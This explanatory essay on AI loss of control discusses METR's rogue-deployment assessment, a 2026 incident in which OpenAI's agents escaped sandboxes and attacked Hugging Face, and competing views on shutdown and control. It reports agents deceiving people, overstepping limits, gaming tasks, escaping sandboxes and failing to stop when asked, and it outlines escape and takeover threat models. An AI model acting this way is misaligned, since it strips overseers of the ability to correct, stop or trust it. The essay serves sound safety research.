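Vermeer described his paper as preliminary. In Hall, he calls stopping an AI system globally "an almost impossible thing to do". He also says local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, which is a good reason to put most effort into the earlier steps.

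### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI system might also start running on its developer's computers in places where nobody had put it. METR calls a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission a *rogue deployment*. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied whether the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them.

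METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were noticeably worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. "Motive" therefore mostly means a willingness to cheat at a task, which also drove the agents in July.

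The companies had some influence over what METR published. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove their own private information, but they had no right to approve the final report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to keep good relations with the companies.

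The July incident fits these plans fairly well. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, but the company did not notice their attack for days. Once OpenAI decided to stop the agents, they did not keep running.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. Its progress report for March to June restated the original findings without revising them, and its August investigation of OpenAI's agents covered only one incident. The four-company findings therefore describe models from early 2026, several generations older than those the companies were using by December.

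## The dispute over whether AI is a separate route to loss of control

Security practitioners and AI safety researchers drew different lessons from the attack on Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that most security practitioners blamed AI companies for skipping basic precautions. Most safety researchers saw a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. They expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

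The dispute involves four overlapping views. The first is that AI is an ordinary technology that good security can control. The second is that AI makes the ordinary risks bigger. The third is that AI is a new kind of risk, because it can work against the people trying to stop it. The fourth is that how people have arranged their controls matters more than whether the risk is called ordinary or new. Some people hold parts of several views.

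### AI as ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it is in a position to change. They argue that greater capability leads to loss of control only if it brings greater power, so people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting what those systems can reach.

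Most of their remedies come from older fields: least privilege, audits, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Knight Capital had no such circuit breaker. They give alignment a smaller role because a model often lacks the context to recognise harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster.

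Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* adds that agents can be easier to restrict than employees. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them. A company can start a new copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox that holds only what the task requires, and delete the copy if the result is bad.

The most serious objection, raised in a reader's comment under that article, is that sandboxes and human approval won't work if the agent can break out or talk people into approving. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July 2026, but through a connection that OpenAI had left in place, so the incident doesn't show whether a well-built sandbox would have held them.

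The OpenAI incident does count against another part of the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to perform reliably in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. At OpenAI, however, the test itself caused the harm, and staff who had noticed some of the warning signs let testing continue.

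The essay also relies on market pressure to improve safety. In self-driving cars, Cruise and Uber had worse safety records than Waymo and fell behind it. But a crash is easy to trace to the company that built the car, whereas nobody traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI until a week after it ended. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem in social media, where harm is hard to attribute and market pressure has worked poorly.

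In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded several of these points, saying they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still call the incidents "primarily a security story" and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't consider control a solved problem. They want research into methods for controlling more capable agents, legal liability for what agents do, and standards that make companies use the methods they already have.

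They also see the incidents as evidence that AI develops gradually enough for people to react. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is reassuring about the public reaction, but less so about operators, because OpenAI missed the attack even though the agents left plenty of traces.

The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since they could start gradually and still end up unlike anything before. Narayanan (2026) partly allows for this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance from AI systems that improve themselves.

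### Finding weaknesses faster

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

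This is an example of how AI could increase an existing risk without creating a new one. According to the companies, no model escaped or disobeyed anyone. People might eventually have found the same weaknesses without AI, but AI found them sooner.

Computers use cryptography to check that commands and software come from someone authorized to control them. Anyone who could forge the digital signatures on software updates could take over the machines that accept them. The joint statement doesn't specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, but Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Claude also helped find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but neither result affected systems in use.

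HAWK shows how such discoveries can help defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on. The internet is already replacing its main cryptographic algorithms, so AI can expose bad candidates before anyone depends on them. The weaknesses announced in December are harder to deal with than HAWK's because they affect cryptography already in use, which every organisation has to replace in its own systems.

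The same concern applies to ordinary software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Some signatories sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial interest in the warning, but they would also be targets.

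The usual reply is that defenders can use AI too. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that a company can search its own code first, and that Google has used language models to improve its automated testing of open-source software. However, a system with a known flaw remains vulnerable until someone installs the repair.

Suppose people find 30 flaws a year in the software a company uses, and the company takes the average of 243 days to patch each one. At any moment, about 20 known flaws are unpatched:

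30 × 243/365 ≈ 20.

If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, so that people find 300 flaws a year, the company has about 200 known flaws unpatched. Equal help therefore favours the attackers unless patching speeds up too. Rushing patches is also risky, as some outages in November 2026 followed rushed patches for flaws that AI had found.

This dangerous period might be temporary, because old software contains a limited number of flaws. Whether it ends depends partly on how many flaws new code adds, and AI now writes much of that code. A low error rate would not be enough if AI also writes much more code than people do. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per line as a programmer but writes four times as much code produces twice as many flaws.

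Reviewers may also miss more of the flaws in code that AI agents write. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes two ways this could happen. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code tends to check whether the two match, even though the explanation may be wrong. And as agents write more of a company's tests and documentation, people come to judge new agents' work by the habits of earlier ones. Both are inferences from public descriptions of how AI companies work, and the paper includes no count of actual flaws. AI also helps companies write more tests and check critical code mathematically, so it could improve new code overall. The argument about new code is therefore less certain than the one about old weaknesses, where AI has already produced results.

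Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that better agents could plausibly shift the balance towards attackers, though they aren't sure. On this point, they largely agree with the people who signed the letter.

### A system that works against its operators

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold the strongest version of the view that AI is a distinct danger. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect *superintelligence*, AI that substantially surpasses people in every field, to pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. Whatever those goals were, pursuing them would give the system a reason to avoid being shut down or corrected.

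They also expect little time to prepare. Within a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. If AI's general abilities grew that quickly, people would have tested their controls only on systems weaker than humans before having to rely on them against a much stronger one.

Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University researchers who studied emergency shutdowns, make a more modest argument about moderately dangerous systems. They distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure, which "have owners who can be ordered to act". In an ordinary accident, every safeguard would fail at once only through extraordinary bad luck, whereas a capable system acting to keep itself running would try to make them all fail.

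Their point about owners doesn't separate AI from conventional software very well. Nobody can order the Tornado Cash pools to stop, Conficker's makers were in hiding, and Morris was willing to help but couldn't. But OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was able to stop them once it knew.

AI is different because the system itself can respond to countermeasures, whereas Conficker's makers had to write a new version. This ability doesn't depend on superintelligence, and laboratory worms have already shown a limited form of it.

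Narayanan and Kapoor think games like Go give a misleading picture of how far AI can surpass people, because chance limits everyone's success in most real work, whereas fast calculation decides a game of chess. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, it would be much harder for an AI system to talk its operators out of shutting it down.

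Hacking may be more like Go, however, because an agent can try an attack, see at once whether it worked and try again thousands of times. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves now single out hacking as something agents can do autonomously. It is also probably the skill a system would most need to escape or stay running.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the danger could turn out to be zero. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. The comparison is a good argument for more research, but a much weaker one for waiting, because the astronomers had seven years to take measurements and nobody knows how long AI researchers have.

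So far, there is little evidence that AI systems have a lasting aim to escape control. The agents in July were mostly trying to pass a test, and METR knew of no serious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial experiments. But the MIRI researchers are predicting how systems that don't exist yet will behave, so the behaviour of today's agents is only weak evidence for or against their prediction.

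### Inadequate control, whatever the cause

Some safety engineers think the argument over categories matters less than how people have organised control. They use *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method that traces hazards to inadequate control as well as to broken parts. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what gives orders to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
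3. For each order, ask how it could cause harm. Someone might fail to give it when necessary, give it when it does damage, give it too early or too late, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

At Knight Capital, one such order was to disconnect SMARS from the market. Staff gave it too late, if they gave it at all, because they had no clear guidance and their monitors didn't show where the trades came from. An engineer could have found both problems in advance without knowing anything about Power Peg.

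Barrett and colleagues applied this approach in December 2025 to a simple case in which people control a system that contains an AI. Many of the causes they found lie with the people. Owners may know they should switch a system off but refuse because their revenue, an essential service or their reputation depends on it. They may relax the rules after avoiding accidents only by luck. They may also trust a system with work it can't do well enough.

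The AI itself can also cause loss of control. A system that checks who is giving it orders could deliberately treat its real operator as an impostor. Fable 5 may have ignored unsigned requests to stop because it honestly doubted who sent them, but an operator might find it hard to tell honest doubt from pretence.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) examined a hypothetical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. Its STPA found that a correct order to stop the agent could come too late because the decision needs approval or the warning is waiting in a queue. At OpenAI in July, the stop order came hours after the alert.

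The researchers also compared the safety policies that AI companies publish. These policies let someone temporarily extend an AI system's use before an audit, but they don't specify who can cut it back or order a pause. Companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

The other method looked at how good controls decay. One part of the company sets the rules for sandboxes, code review and alerts, and its staff may loosen each rule slightly to speed up work or reduce false alarms, until several safeguards are too weak at once. A model upgrade can have a similar effect overnight if the monitoring is still set up for the older model. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the same tradition to AI, therefore treats loss of control as an unfolding process more than a single moment. OpenAI's two months of missed warnings fit that description well.

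The analysis of decaying controls is weakest on deliberate evasion. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent adapting its behaviour to avoid monitoring would break this assumption. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for superintelligence, and they don't cover groups of cooperating agents, which OpenAI faced. They add that the method could still be useful if no set of controls would work, because designers might learn from it that they shouldn't build the system.

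Neither study estimates how likely the hazards it describes are. An operator with five safeguards needs to know whether they will fail separately or together, and that depends heavily on whether something is trying to defeat them. An AI's aims therefore still matter, even if the structure of control is the right place to start.

### The argument from computer viruses

According to a popular argument, nobody could unplug computer viruses and worms, so nobody will be able to unplug AI. The argument is right that one switch can't stop many copies. Colgan and colleagues accept this and note that some agents seem able to move quickly to "almost any device".

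That applies much more to a small program than to a large model. If a third of a worm's attacks succeed, each copy has to find more than three vulnerable machines for the worm to keep spreading. If only one machine in 100 has the hardware to run the worm's AI model, each copy has to find more than 300. The worm could install smaller programs on the other 99, but those would still depend on the few machines that run the model.

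The argument also exaggerates how much control people lost to worms. People failed to remove every copy, but any owner could switch off an infected computer. The Morris worm was gone from most machines within days. WannaCry is still spreading, but a registered domain name stops it from encrypting files.

A few remaining copies of an AI model could be more dangerous than those of ordinary malware. Conficker's abandoned copies kept spreading but did little else without orders from their makers. A capable model could keep working towards a goal without new orders, provided it still had suitable hardware.

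None of this applies to a model that has never left its developer's data centre. OpenAI stopped its agents by shutting down its own runs, without having to find copies elsewhere. In that situation, the bigger problem may be whether the owner is willing to shut the model down. Barrett and colleagues warn that a company may badly want to keep a profitable AI system running. Tornado Cash is a better comparison here than a worm like Conficker, because people choose to run it on their computers.

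The hardware limit may not last. If small models become capable enough to direct their own spread on cheap devices, as Anthropic's researchers expect, the comparison with worms will become much stronger.

### What would count against each view

| View | Evidence that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI is ordinary technology | Agents escape from well-built sandboxes despite limited permissions and close monitoring, or persuade trained staff to act against their own interests | OpenAI's agents escaped, but its precautions were poor |
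| AI enlarges ordinary risks | Successful attacks become rarer as defenders use AI to find and repair flaws first | Defenders found the weaknesses in HAWK before anyone relied on it, but patching remains slow |
| AI is a distinct route | Much more capable models reliably accept shutdown, even when they don't suspect a test and have a task to finish | The best models almost always stopped when they could verify the request, but they may have recognised many of the tests |
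| Structure matters more than the type of system | Under identical controls, replacing one model with another makes a large difference | Under identical conditions, seven models failed to stop in between 0 and 11.7 percent of tests |

The view that AI is a separate route to loss of control is the hardest to test, because a model that was hiding its aims would also behave well. A model's good behaviour is stronger evidence that it has no hidden aims when researchers can show that it didn't know it was being watched, or can detect its aims without relying on its behaviour.

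The shutdown tests offer some support to people who emphasise structure, though the models differed. For Fable 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B, adding signatures to verify who had sent a request made a bigger difference than the gap between the best and worst models with signatures. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed slightly more often with signatures than without.
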